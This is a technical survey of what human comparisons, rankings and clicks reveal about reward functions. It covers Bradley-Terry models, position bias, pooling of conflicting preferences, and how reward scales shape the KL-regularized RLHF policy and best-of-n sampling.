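In robotics and games, people often compare two clips of behavior, and the reward function gives a number to every step. Starting from situation $s_t$, the robot takes action $a_t$ and ends up in situation $s_{t+1}$. The clip's total is called its return:

$$G = \sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which changes to $R$ would leave people's choices the same.

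One such change is potential shaping. Choose a number $\Phi(s)$ for every situation, with zero for situations that end the task, and let

$$R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Each step adds a term that the next step subtracts, so over a whole run only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. If $\Phi$ is the same for every starting situation, all returns shift by the same constant. In a game without discounting, for example, the learned reward might include five points for picking up a key and a loss of five points when the player uses it or the game ends.

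| What people compare | What remains unknown about the reward |
|---|---|
| Clips of any length, with Bradley-Terry noise | Rewards for impossible steps |
| Whole runs, with Bradley-Terry noise | Potential shaping; rewards for steps that no run reaches |
| Clips of any length, without noise | At least the scale and rewards for impossible steps; in some environments, everything except the order of the step rewards and which ones are zero |
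| Gambles over whole runs, without noise | Potential shaping; the scale; rewards for steps that no run reaches |

The two rows with noise apply when the researcher knows how large the noise is. Comparing clips of any length reveals the most because people can compare a single step with no step at all, which fixes the zero point. Skalse and colleagues stress that noisy comparisons reveal more than noiseless ones only because their model specifies the exact shape of the noise.

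Some of these ambiguities are harmless. If every reward function that fits the data leads to the same decision, it doesn't matter which one the model learns. Adding a constant to every score, or multiplying every score by a positive number, doesn't change the ranking of candidates for one request. Potential shaping doesn't change which policies are optimal. These changes may still matter when the score is used in other ways to train a policy.

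A harmless ambiguity in a learned reward can become harmful in a new environment. Watching what people do, instead of asking them to compare clips, reveals at most the average reward of each action over its possible outcomes. If an action is equally likely to win or lose, a reward of 10 for winning and 0 for losing averages 5, and so does a reward of 0 for winning and 10 for losing. If the chance of winning rises to 90%, the averages become 9 and 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any action whose odds have changed, a reward learned this way could have any average under the new odds.

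How people judge a clip also affects what their comparisons identify. The table assumes they add up the clip's rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge by regret, meaning how far the decisions in the clip fall short of the best possible ones. In one of their examples, the first clip ends with a car speeding toward a brick wall it hasn't yet hit. In the second, a car escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher return because only the scrape reduces it, but the second has less regret.

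The return and regret models differ in what choices reveal about the reward function. Suppose a robot loses one point for every step until it reaches a goal, so the best policy is to go straight there. If we add two points to every step, the robot gains a point per step, and the best policy is never to arrive. This change raises the returns of two equally long clips by the same amount, so people who judge by return would make the same choices under both reward functions. People who judge by regret would choose differently, because the change reverses which actions are good. Knox and colleagues prove that an unlimited number of regret-based comparisons always identifies a reward function with the right optimal policies, whether or not the choices are noisy.

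In a delivery game played on a grid, the regret model predicted people's preferences better than the return model and led to better policies. The regret model assumes that people can recognize good decisions, which is less likely in tasks they don't understand. The two models agree when both clips start from the same situation, end the task and involve no chance. Two finished replies to one prompt meet these conditions if nothing follows them, so the choice between the models matters more for tasks with many steps.

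### When choices don't fit the Bradley-Terry model

A developer can fit Bradley-Terry scores to any set of comparisons, whether or not people chose that way. For a given request, let $m_{ij}$ be the share of records in which response $i$ beats response $j$. Pukdee and colleagues show that the data fit the model exactly when each response $i$ has a positive weight $h_i$ such that, for every pair that people compare,

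$$\frac{m_{ij}}{m_{ji}} = \frac{h_i}{h_j}.$$

One way to guarantee this is to draw the winner and the loser of each record independently. If $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the probabilities of drawing a response as the winner and as the loser, the model learns the score

$$r(x, y) = \log \frac{p_+(y \mid x)}{p_-(y \mid x)}.$$

Suppose a developer creates artificial comparisons from our four replies by drawing a "preferred" reply and a "rejected" reply independently. The preferred reply is A, B, C or D with probabilities of 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/8, and the rejected reply is equally likely to be any of them. Dividing the first set of probabilities by the second gives 0.5, 1, 2 and 0.5, which are proportional to the original appeal weights. C is the preferred reply in 80% of the records that pair it with A, and the Bradley-Terry model recovers the same score gaps as before, although nobody has chosen anything.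 A good fit therefore doesn't show that the scores describe anyone's preferences. The model may fit badly when the two replies aren't independent, as when the preferred reply is an edited version of the rejected one, a common way to build such datasets.

When the data don't fit, the trained model is a compromise. Let $q_{ij}$ be the share of all comparisons that involve the pair $i$ and $j$, $p^*_{ij}$ the true rate at which $i$ beats $j$, and $p_{ij}$ the rate that the model predicts. With unlimited data, the average pairwise loss is

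$$L = \text{constant} + \sum_{\text{pairs}} q_{ij} \left[ p^*_{ij} \log \frac{p^*_{ij}}{p_{ij}} + (1 - p^*_{ij}) \log \frac{1 - p^*_{ij}}{1 - p_{ij}} \right].$$

The part in brackets is the KL divergence between the true and predicted results for one pair. The constant doesn't depend on the scores, so training finds the Bradley-Terry model with the smallest average divergence from the true win rates, weighting each pair by how often people compared it. Pukdee and colleagues call this a KL projection.

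If some set of scores matches every win rate, all the divergences can be zero and the weights don't matter. Otherwise, collecting different pairs can change the scores, even if nobody's preferences change. In the three-item example from Duchi, Mackey and Jordan, the model scored B 0.62 above C, although C won every comparison between them. Those comparisons made up 4% of the data. If people instead compared each of the three pairs 1,000 times, with the same win rates, the model would score C 1.42 above B.

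Near-duplicate responses shift scores for the same reason, and collecting new comparisons from a policy that has changed during training can do so too.

Pukdee and colleagues checked the theorem with simulated preferences. They took a set of win rates that fit Bradley-Terry and altered it so that it no longer fit but had the same projection. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the learned scores approached the same target in both cases. The average error in predicted win rates fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points for the original preferences and from 10.2 to 6.6 points for the altered ones. More data could not remove the error caused by fitting the wrong model.

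### How much more a full ranking reveals

Even when selections identify the order of the candidates, finding it may take many more selections than full rankings. Alovisetti and colleagues study people who see the same $K$ candidates every time and either rank them all or pick a winner. The goal is to put every pair of candidates in the right order unless their scores differ by less than a tolerance $\varepsilon$, with a chance of failure of at most $\delta$. Let $V$ be an upper limit on the variance of the noise in each candidate's total, and $P_{\min}$ the probability that the least popular candidate wins. In the worst case, the number of responses needed is of the order of

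$$\frac{V}{\varepsilon^2} \ \text{ for full rankings} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{V}{P_{\min}\,\varepsilon^2} \ \text{ for winners only}.$$

These expressions omit constants and logarithmic factors, including the effects of $K$ and $\delta$. Alovisetti and colleagues prove that their algorithms achieve these rates and that no algorithm can do substantially better. In both cases, halving the tolerance quadruples the data needed. The extra factor of $1/P_{\min}$ arises because a selection helps order two candidates only when one of them wins.

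In the four-reply example, $P_{\min}$ is 1/8, so the worst-case number of selections needed grows by a factor of eight. The difference can be smaller for a particular pair. To put B ahead of A by three standard errors, we'd need about 72 full rankings or 207 selections. If we add a fifth reply with a weight of 92, it receives most of the selections and $P_{\min}$ falls to 1/100. We'd then need about 2,700 selections, but still only 72 rankings.

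Ranking five replies takes more effort than picking one, so fewer responses don't always mean less work. A developer who cares only about the best candidates has less reason to worry about $P_{\min}$. Alovisetti and colleagues note that earlier work by Saha and Gopalan avoided this factor by measuring errors in appeal weights, so that confusing two unpopular candidates adds little error. Leaving the favorite off some slates, so that people choose among the rest, would also help, but the setup used by Alovisetti and colleagues doesn't include this.

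### Separating relevance from position

People who click on search results may not look at every candidate. In the position-based model, the click rate for candidate $y$ at position $k$ is the examination probability $\theta_k$ times the relevance $\rho(y)$. Doubling every relevance and halving every examination probability leaves the click rates unchanged, so clicks can identify relevance only up to scale. This is enough to rank the candidates, but clicks may not identify even relative relevance if the logged rankings vary too little.

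*Identifiability Matters* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that clicks identify relevance up to scale if and only if the identifiability graph is connected. This graph has a dot for each position and a line between two positions if the log contains the same item in both, where an item means a candidate for a particular request.

To see why connection is enough, suppose that other values, $\theta'$ and $\rho'$, produce the same click rates as the true ones, and that none of the values is zero. If item $y$ has appeared in positions $k$ and $l$, then $\theta_k\rho(y) = \theta'_k\rho'(y)$ and $\theta_l\rho(y) = \theta'_l\rho'(y)$. Rearranging gives

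$$\frac{\theta'_k}{\theta_k} = \frac{\rho(y)}{\rho'(y)} = \frac{\theta'_l}{\theta_l}.$$

Any two positions joined by a line in the graph therefore have the same ratio. If the graph is connected, all positions, and thus all items, have the same ratio, so $\rho'$ is $\rho$ multiplied by a constant.

If the graph is not connected, we can split the positions into two groups that share no items. If we then multiply the relevance of every item in one group by some number and divide that group's examination probabilities by the same number, no click rate changes, but items in that group may move ahead of or behind items in the other group.

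Suppose A and B alternate between the first two positions, while C and D alternate between the last two. As before, the examination probabilities are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, and the relevances are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1. The click rates would be the same if people looked at the third position as often as the first and the fourth as often as the second, and C and D had relevances of only 0.1 and 0.025. B would then be the best reply instead of C. Showing B in the third position for a while would reveal which values are correct, since its click rate there would be 0.05 under the true values and 0.2 under the alternative ones.

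If a log's graph has several separate pieces, the number of such swaps needed is one less than the number of pieces. If swaps are impractical, the developer can assume that two similar positions get equal attention. Chen and colleagues tested both remedies on simulated data whose graph had two pieces. A standard method predicted clicks almost perfectly, but its relevance estimates had a correlation of only 0.71 with the true values. The correlation rose to 1.00 with a swap and 0.98 with the equal-attention assumption.

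More realistic models of attention are also harder to identify. Chen and colleagues treated each combination of position and result type in TianGong-ST, a real search log, as a separate condition. This produced 20,704 conditions, and the graph broke into 2,900 pieces.

Items shown in different positions don't always have to be identical to limit the ambiguity in their scores. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) studies a common model that adds a position term to a relevance term and converts the sum into a click probability. The ambiguity is a separate shift between the two terms at each position. If relevance depends smoothly on an item's features, having similar items in two positions means that the shifts at those positions must also be similar. When relevance can change by at most $L$ per unit of distance between feature vectors, the two shifts can differ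 by at most $2L$ times the distance between the items.

In simulations, models that used features recovered the position effects from a log in which the order never changed, while a model with a separate relevance value for every item could not. But with many features, few items are close neighbors, and a flexible network may have a very large $L$, so using features also relies on extrapolation.

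As with pairwise comparisons, the choice of which data to collect affects the estimates when the model is wrong. In another simulation, the old ranker used all 136 features, but the new model had only 100 of them. The new model's estimates of position bias were wrong, and the errors grew as the old ranker's order became less random. Hager and colleagues prove that the old ranker has no such effect if the model is correct and can be identified from the log.

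### When the same features affect liking and feedback

ImplicitRM, which learns from copied chatbot replies, models the copy rate as the chance $p$ that the user likes the reply times the chance $a$ that they are disposed to act. Both chances depend on the same prompt and reply, so each reply is a separate dot in the identifiability graph, with no lines between dots. Chen and colleagues describe the same extreme case for search, where a ranker that gives every document a relevance of 1 can fit the clicks perfectly if the attention model accounts for all the differences in clicks.

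Suppose users copy a factual answer 20% of the time and a friendly reply 5% of the time.

| Reply | Copy rate | Explanation 1: likes × acts | Explanation 2: likes × acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answer | 20% | 80% × 25% | 40% × 50% |
| Friendly reply | 5% | 20% × 25% | 80% × 6.25% |

Users prefer the factual answer in the first explanation and the friendly reply in the second. Even unlimited copying data would not show which explanation is right. Assuming that $p$ and $a$ vary smoothly doesn't help, because we can multiply $p$ by any smooth function and divide $a$ by it without changing their product, as long as both stay between 0 and 1. Users must like a reply at least as often as they copy it, so they like the factual answer at least 20% of the time and the friendly reply at least 5% of the time, but these limits don't show which one they prefer.

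Under the stronger assumption that users' tendency to act depends only on the prompt, copy rates correctly rank replies to the same prompt, because that tendency multiplies all their copy rates by the same factor. We still can't use copy rates to compare replies to different prompts. The assumption fails if users copy tables more often than paragraphs they like equally well.

Changing the size of the copy button at random would show how much its size affects copying, but each reply's own tendency to attract copies would remain unknown. Asking a random sample of users whether they liked the reply would measure $p$ directly, if those who answer are typical of the rest.

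## Pooling choices from people who disagree

A model trained on everyone's choices gives each candidate a single score, even when people's tastes differ. How that score combines conflicting preferences depends on the training method, and often no one has decided how it should.

Suppose people compare two replies, P and Q, and always pick the one they prefer.

| Group | Share of people | Utility of P | Utility of Q | Pick |
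|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 1 | 0.9 | P |
| Second | 40% | 0 | 10 | Q |
| Average | | 0.6 | 4.54 | |

P wins 60% of the comparisons, so a Bradley-Terry model gives P a score 0.41 higher than Q's, even though Q's average utility is more than seven times P's.

The averages are meaningful only if a unit of utility is the same size for everyone, and we cannot test that from these choices. If we divide the second group's utilities by 100, each person's choices stay the same, but P now has the higher average, 0.6 against 0.58. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, connect this problem to Arrow's theorem, which states that no voting procedure can meet certain basic conditions of fairness and efficiency all at once. They cite a 1977 result that the theorem depends on assuming utilities cannot be compared between people.

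If we assume that everyone's choices are equally noisy, that noise can provide a common unit of utility. Under separate Bradley-Terry models with the same noise, the first group would pick P only 52% of the time, while the second would almost always pick Q. Q would then win 68% of all comparisons, consistent with its higher average utility. However, a utility gap of 10 produces nearly the same choices as a gap of 5. If the first group preferred P by 2 instead of 0.1, P would win 53% of comparisons, although Q's average utility would still be 2.8 higher. *The Sign Estimator*, which proposes a different way to combine feedback, also describes the standard method's tendency to give weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

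### Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out how the standard method combines preferences. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but that the model cannot see, such as who is choosing. Let $p(i,j)$ be the share of comparisons between candidates $i$ and $j$ that $i$ wins across the whole population, with $p(i,i) = 1/2$. The Borda count of $i$, named after a voting rule, is its average win rate over all $n$ candidates:

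$$\text{BC}(i) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} p(i,j).$$

The theorem is that fitting Bradley-Terry scores to pooled comparisons ranks the candidates by Borda count. It assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give each candidate any score. It also allows a penalty on large scores. Without the penalty, the reason is short. At the minimum of the loss, each candidate's predicted average win rate matches the real one:

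$$\sum_j \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} = \sum_j p(i,j).$$

The left side is the same increasing function of $r_i$ for every candidate, so a higher Borda count always means a higher score.

With two candidates, this is a majority vote, but with three or more, a candidate that few people love can come first. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) gives an example with three equally common types of reader.

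| Reader | Short summary | Medium summary | Long summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers long | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Prefers short | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

If each reader follows a Bradley-Terry model, the medium summary beats each of the others 50.3% of the time and gets the highest score, despite its lower average utility. If readers chose without noise, it would win 67% of the time.

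Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda count and average utility rank candidates in the same order if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every candidate, apart from some unusual distributions. The summaries violate this condition because people disagree about the short and long ones but not about the medium one. The learned scores can put two candidates in the wrong order even when a majority prefers the candidate with the higher average utility in every pair. No algorithm can always recover the order of the averages from anonymous comparisons, because two populations with opposite averages can make identical choices, as in the example of P and Q.

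The ranking can also depend on which candidates people compare, as it can with other data that a Bradley-Terry model can't fit exactly. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, the second of three responses has the highest average utility. It scores highest when the third response makes up 2% of the sampled responses, but the first overtakes it when that share rises to 4%. The first response narrowly loses to the second but beats the third more often than the second does, so extra comparisons with the third raise its score relative to the second's.

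To see how common this sensitivity is, Shirali and colleagues estimated different groups' utilities from their answers to 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. For 306 questions, some change in how often each answer appeared in comparisons would alter the Borda ranking, and for 136 it would alter the winner. These figures come from survey answers rather than chatbot replies, so they don't show how often a reward model's ranking would change.

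Borda count gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. Someone who slightly prefers B to C can help B by also voting for A and D over C, which lowers C's average win rate.

Still, average utility isn't always a better goal. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are aid for low-income students. Pooled training makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which slightly benefits most users but greatly harms the students who need the grants. Giving strong preferences more weight would help those students, but the researchers warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

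### Detecting hidden differences

Siththaranjan and colleagues also propose a way to detect hidden context. Instead of one score, their model gives each candidate a distribution of utilities, in one version a normal distribution with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$. When $i$ beats $j$, the loss is

$$\ell = -\log \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_i - \mu_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2}}\right),$$

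where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal draw falls below $z$. After training, they calculate

$$r^2 = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\mu)}{\operatorname{Var}(\mu) + \text{average of } \sigma^2},$$

the share of the variation in utility that the visible text explains. A low value suggests that something hidden affects the choices.

They tested this on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which some comparisons are based on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. The model's input did not indicate which goal applied to each comparison. The model's $r^2$ was 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data, but 0.53 on the two combined.

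The distributions also helped with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers. A standard reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful response to the safe one for 25% of these prompts. A second version of the new method, which can learn distributions of other shapes, reduced this to 13% when the researchers scored each response near the bottom of its distribution instead of at the mean. It judged helpfulness with 66% accuracy, compared with 68% for the standard model.

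A low $r^2$ does not prove that people disagree, because one person's inconsistency would lower it too. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines whether split votes reflect lasting differences between people or ties that a forced choice hides.

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) proves that one choice between two options per person cannot answer such questions. If half the population likes length exactly as much as the other half dislikes it, people's choices split 50–50 on every pair, just as they would if nobody cared about length.

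Picks from three options can distinguish these populations. Suppose each step from short to medium to long adds 3 to a reply's score for half the people and subtracts 3 for the rest. The short and long replies would then get 48% of the picks each and the medium one 5%, whereas each reply would get a third if everyone were indifferent. Chidambaram and colleagues draw on an earlier theorem that picks from three options identify the whole distribution of tastes, even if each person picks only once. The theorem requires that scores be weighted sums of known features and that those features vary enough.

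### Populations that produce the same rankings

Without known features, even full rankings may not be enough. A mixture of Plackett-Luce models divides the population into $k$ types, each with its own appeal weights:

$$P(\text{ranking}) = \sum_{t=1}^{k} \alpha_t \, P_t(\text{ranking}),$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the share of people of type $t$ and $P_t$ is the Plackett-Luce probability under that type's weights. Fang and colleagues call such mixtures "notoriously difficult to analyze".

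The table describes two populations that rank three replies, X, Y and Z.

| Population | Share of people | Weight of X | Weight of Y | Weight of Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| | 50% | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| Second | 30% | 8 | 46 | 46 |
| | 70% | 68 | 16 | 16 |

Every possible ranking is as common in one population as in the other. For example, 25% of people in each rank the replies X, Y, Z, and 13.9% rank them Y, Z, X. Yet X is the least appealing reply to half the people in the first population and to only 30% in the second. X's average score exceeds Y's by 0.69 in the first population and by 0.49 in the second.

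Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016) prove in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* that such pairs of populations exist whenever there are $k$ types and at most $2k - 1$ candidates. With two types, four candidates are enough to rule them out. They cite a study that found four voting blocs in rankings of five candidates in an Irish election. Five candidates are too few to guarantee a unique set of four blocs, so a different set might explain the votes equally well.

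People rarely rank every candidate, so Zhao and Xia (2019) studied feedback shorter than a full ranking in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*. The table gives their results for two types of people and at least four candidates.

| Feedback | Always identifies both types? |
|---|---|
| Top two, in order | No |
| Rankings of every pair and every set of three | No |
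| Top three, in order | Yes |
| Top two in order, plus choices from every pair | Yes |
| Single picks from every set of two, three and four | Yes |
| Rankings of every set of four | Yes |

A log of single picks therefore needs slates of different sizes and contents. The failures may be rare, though. *Learning an arbitrary mixture of two multinomial logits* (2020) shows that for two types they make up a negligible share of all possible weights. Zhao and colleagues prove a similar result for more types when there are enough candidates, and ten candidates are enough for up to 24 types.

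### What information about people adds

A developer who knows which choices came from the same person could fit a separate model for each person if each made enough choices. But people often make only a few. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) cites a dataset from LM Arena, a site where users compare language models, with 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

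Even two choices per person help. Shirali and colleagues study direct alignment, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Their goal is the average reward across types of user. If $\Delta$ is one person's score gap between two responses, $\bar\Delta$ is the average gap and $s$ is the Bradley-Terry curve, then the win rate across the population is approximately

$$s(\bar\Delta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, s''(\bar\Delta) \operatorname{Var}(\Delta).$$

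Standard training keeps only the first term. Anonymous data cannot reliably supply the variance in the second, but pairs of choices by the same person can. Suppose people split 50–50 between two responses. If everyone is indifferent, the chance that a person asked twice would pick the first response both times is 25%. If half the people pick it 95% of the time and the other half 5%, that chance rises to 45%. People don't have to answer the same question twice, because a model can learn these joint probabilities from pairs of different questions. In a small simulation, the correction moved the policy toward the responses with the highest average reward, although it remained an approximation.

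With full information, someone of each type labels every comparison. Shirali and colleagues then get a consistent method, one that finds the right policy with unlimited data, by training only on unanimous comparisons. For $m$ equally common types with gaps $\Delta_1, \dots, \Delta_m$, the Bradley-Terry model gives

$$\frac{P(\text{all pick the first})}{P(\text{all pick the second})} = \prod_{u=1}^{m} e^{\Delta_u} = e^{m\bar\Delta},$$

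so unanimous votes reveal the average gap. The drawback is how much data this discards. If every type is indifferent, four types agree 12.5% of the time and ten types only 0.2%. The researchers prove that with more than three types, any consistent loss of this kind must ignore every comparison on which the types disagree. Direct training can therefore be consistent or make efficient use of the data, but not both.

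The researchers tested the unanimous method on a language model with three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. The trained policy's preferences matched the average reward in 71.7% of test cases, compared with 67.4% for standard training. But the researchers drew new votes on each pair until all three types agreed, and the comparison doesn't count the votes they discarded. They suggest a more practical alternative: train a reward model for each type, average the rewards and use the result to relabel the data. This uses every label but requires training and storing several models.

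Aiyer and Shao ask how many times each person would have to repeat a comparison to reveal the order of the options' average utilities. Suppose the first option wins $W$ of $d$ repeats. They estimate the gap between the person's utilities for the two options as $H_W - H_{d-W}$, where $H_k = 1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/k$ and $H_0 = 0$. For someone who picks C over A 80% of the time, the true gap is 1.39. The estimate averages 0.6 with one comparison, 1.17 with four and 1.36 with ten. This bias shrinks exponentially with the number of repeats, so halving the smallest difference in average utility that the method must detect adds only a fixed number of repeats. No method can do substantially better in the worst case. The result assumes that repeated answers are independent, which is unlikely if people remember what they said.

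Response times might make repe 

ated choices from each person unnecessary. Echenique and colleagues assume that a person gathers noisy evidence until the evidence for one option reaches a threshold, so a stronger preference usually produces a faster choice. They prove that choices and response times together can recover the average utility gap even if each person is anonymous and chooses only once. However, everyone must have the same threshold, or a cautious person will look like someone with weak preferences. The method worked on simulated data and on an existing dataset of choices between rewards at different times. It may be harder to apply to long chatbot replies, since response times did not improve ResponseRank's reward models.

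### Personalized and pooled scores

A ranking service can often identify the person choosing and include their history in the request $x$, so that the same candidate gets different scores for different people. Alibaba's model, for example, predicts whether a given shopper will click a given query. RLHF usually pools its annotators' choices into one reward model and one policy, and an ordinary reward model has no input that identifies the person asking.

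Pooling makes sense when there is little data about each person. Two or three votes are too few to train a separate model, and a new user hasn't voted at all. Pooling also averages out individual mistakes. Shirali and colleagues add that a single policy may be preferable where a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. For example, answers about a medicine should state the same maximum dose for everyone, even if some people prefer longer answers than others.

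Pooling choices can serve many people badly. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much average utility a method can lose in the worst case. It puts utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and assumes that everyone follows a Bradley-Terry model with the same noise. If people pick a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 about 99% of the time, then for some populations, no method that uses one comparison per person can guarantee more than 39% of the best possible average utility. When people choose very consistently, the worst case for standard RLHF is at least about twice as bad as this limit. Typical losses may be much smaller than in these extreme cases.

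*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) makes a related argument about companies that compete for users. If each company must treat all its users alike, every user can end up with almost nothing, even when a good shared rule exists. This is a theoretical result and doesn't show how real markets behave.

Some methods fall between one score for everyone and a separate model for each person. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) studies reward models in which everyone shares the same learned features but each person weights them differently. The model learns the features from everyone's choices, so each person has to supply only enough data to estimate their own weights. This works only if the users are diverse enough to reveal the features that matter. If nobody in the data cares about brevity, the model may not learn to recognize it for a later user who does.

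Knowing who gave each label also lets a developer decide how much each person's preferences count. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that standard RLHF can recover any chosen weighted average of individuals' preferences if the developer weights their labels separately for each comparison. Shirali and colleagues use equal weights but note that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight. They regard the choice of weights as a social and political decision, not a purely technical one.

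## Why generating text asks more of a score than ranking does

Suppose a search company and a chatbot developer train the same score on the same people's choices. The search company needs only the order of its candidates. The chatbot developer also relies on the sizes of the gaps between scores and on the scores of responses that nobody has compared.

### The policy that RLHF aims for

For a given request $x$, RLHF looks for the policy with the highest average reward after the KL penalty:

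$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[ r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

This problem has an exact solution. The reward $r$ equals $\beta \log e^{r/\beta}$, so we can move it inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}.$$

The denominator would be a probability distribution if it added up to 1 over all possible responses. Dividing it by its total, $Z(x)$, turns it into one:

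$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Written in terms of $\pi^*$, the objective becomes

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

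*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same derivation line by line. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the result as an update of beliefs, with the starting policy as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence. The rewards don't have to come from people, and *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) also applies the formula to rewards for verifiably correct answers. In practice, training only approximates $\pi^*$, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every text a language model might write, which nobody can compute.

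### Order and gap size

Suppose the starting policy produces each of our four replies a quarter of the time, $\beta$ is 1, and each reply's reward is the logarithm of its appeal weight. The table shows the best policy for these rewards and for the same rewards doubled.

| Reply | Reward | Policy | Doubled reward | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 12.5% | 0 | 4.5% |
| B | 0.69 | 25% | 1.39 | 18% |
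| C | 1.39 | 50% | 2.77 | 73% |
| D | 0 | 12.5% | 0 | 4.5% |

A ranker puts C first with both the original and the doubled rewards. With the original rewards, the policy writes each reply as often as people would pick it from the slate, but doubling the rewards makes it write C almost three-quarters of the time.

The formula for the odds between two replies shows what the policy takes from the scores:

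$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{C})}{\pi^*(\text{B})} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{C})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{B})} \times e^{(r_C - r_B)/\beta}.$$

Choices don't determine the scale of the scores, but $\beta$ can compensate, since doubling both $\beta$ and the rewards leaves the policy unchanged. However, no value of $\beta$ can correct gaps between scores that are wrong relative to each other. If a reward model scored B at 0.69 and C at 0.70, the ranking would be no worse, but the policy would write B and C about a third of the time each. Learned gaps are also smaller on subjects that labelers judge less consistently, so RLHF with a single $\beta$ will change answers on those subjects less.

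A ranking service may also need accurate gaps between scores. If it adds the learned score to other signals before sorting, the size of the gap between two items determines whether the other signals can reverse their order.

Adding a constant to every reward for one request doesn't change the best ranking or the best policy, but it can disrupt training. Policy-gradient methods, the usual reinforcement learning algorithms for RLHF, draw a response $y$ from the policy and adjust the policy according to its reward. At the start of training in our example, each draw pushes the network's output for C by

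$$r(y)\,\big(\mathbf{1}[y = \text{C}] - \pi(\text{C})\big).$$

The average push is 0.22. Adding 100 to every reward leaves that average unchanged, but each draw now pushes by about +76 if it is C and about −25 otherwise. Developers therefore subtract a baseline, such as the average reward of other responses to the same request. This removes most of the noise without changing the average push.

Small gaps between rewards slow training down. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the variance of the rewards that the reward model gives to the policy's own responses. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer.

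A reward model can therefore order every pair correctly and still train a policy more slowly than a model that gets nearly every pair wrong. The proof covers only a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each response. However, in Razin and colleagues' experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on an imperfect reward model sometimes worked better than training on the true reward, because the imperfect model separated the responses more widely. The same reward model may separate one policy's responses well and another's hardly at all, so its benchmark accuracy isn't enough to predict how well it will train a particular policy.

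### Picking the best of several samples

Best-of-$n$ sampling falls between ranking and RLHF. A language model writes $n$ responses to a request, a reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. The language model doesn't change.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the probability that the user sees response $y$ when no two responses have the same score:

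$$\pi^{(n)}(y \mid x) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n,$$

where $F(y)$ is the chance that a single sample scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the chance that it scores lower. If the language model writes each of our four replies a quarter of the time, the best of four samples is C 68% of the time and B 25%. A and D share the rest if we break ties at random. Doubling the rewards changes none of these figures, because the formula uses only the order.

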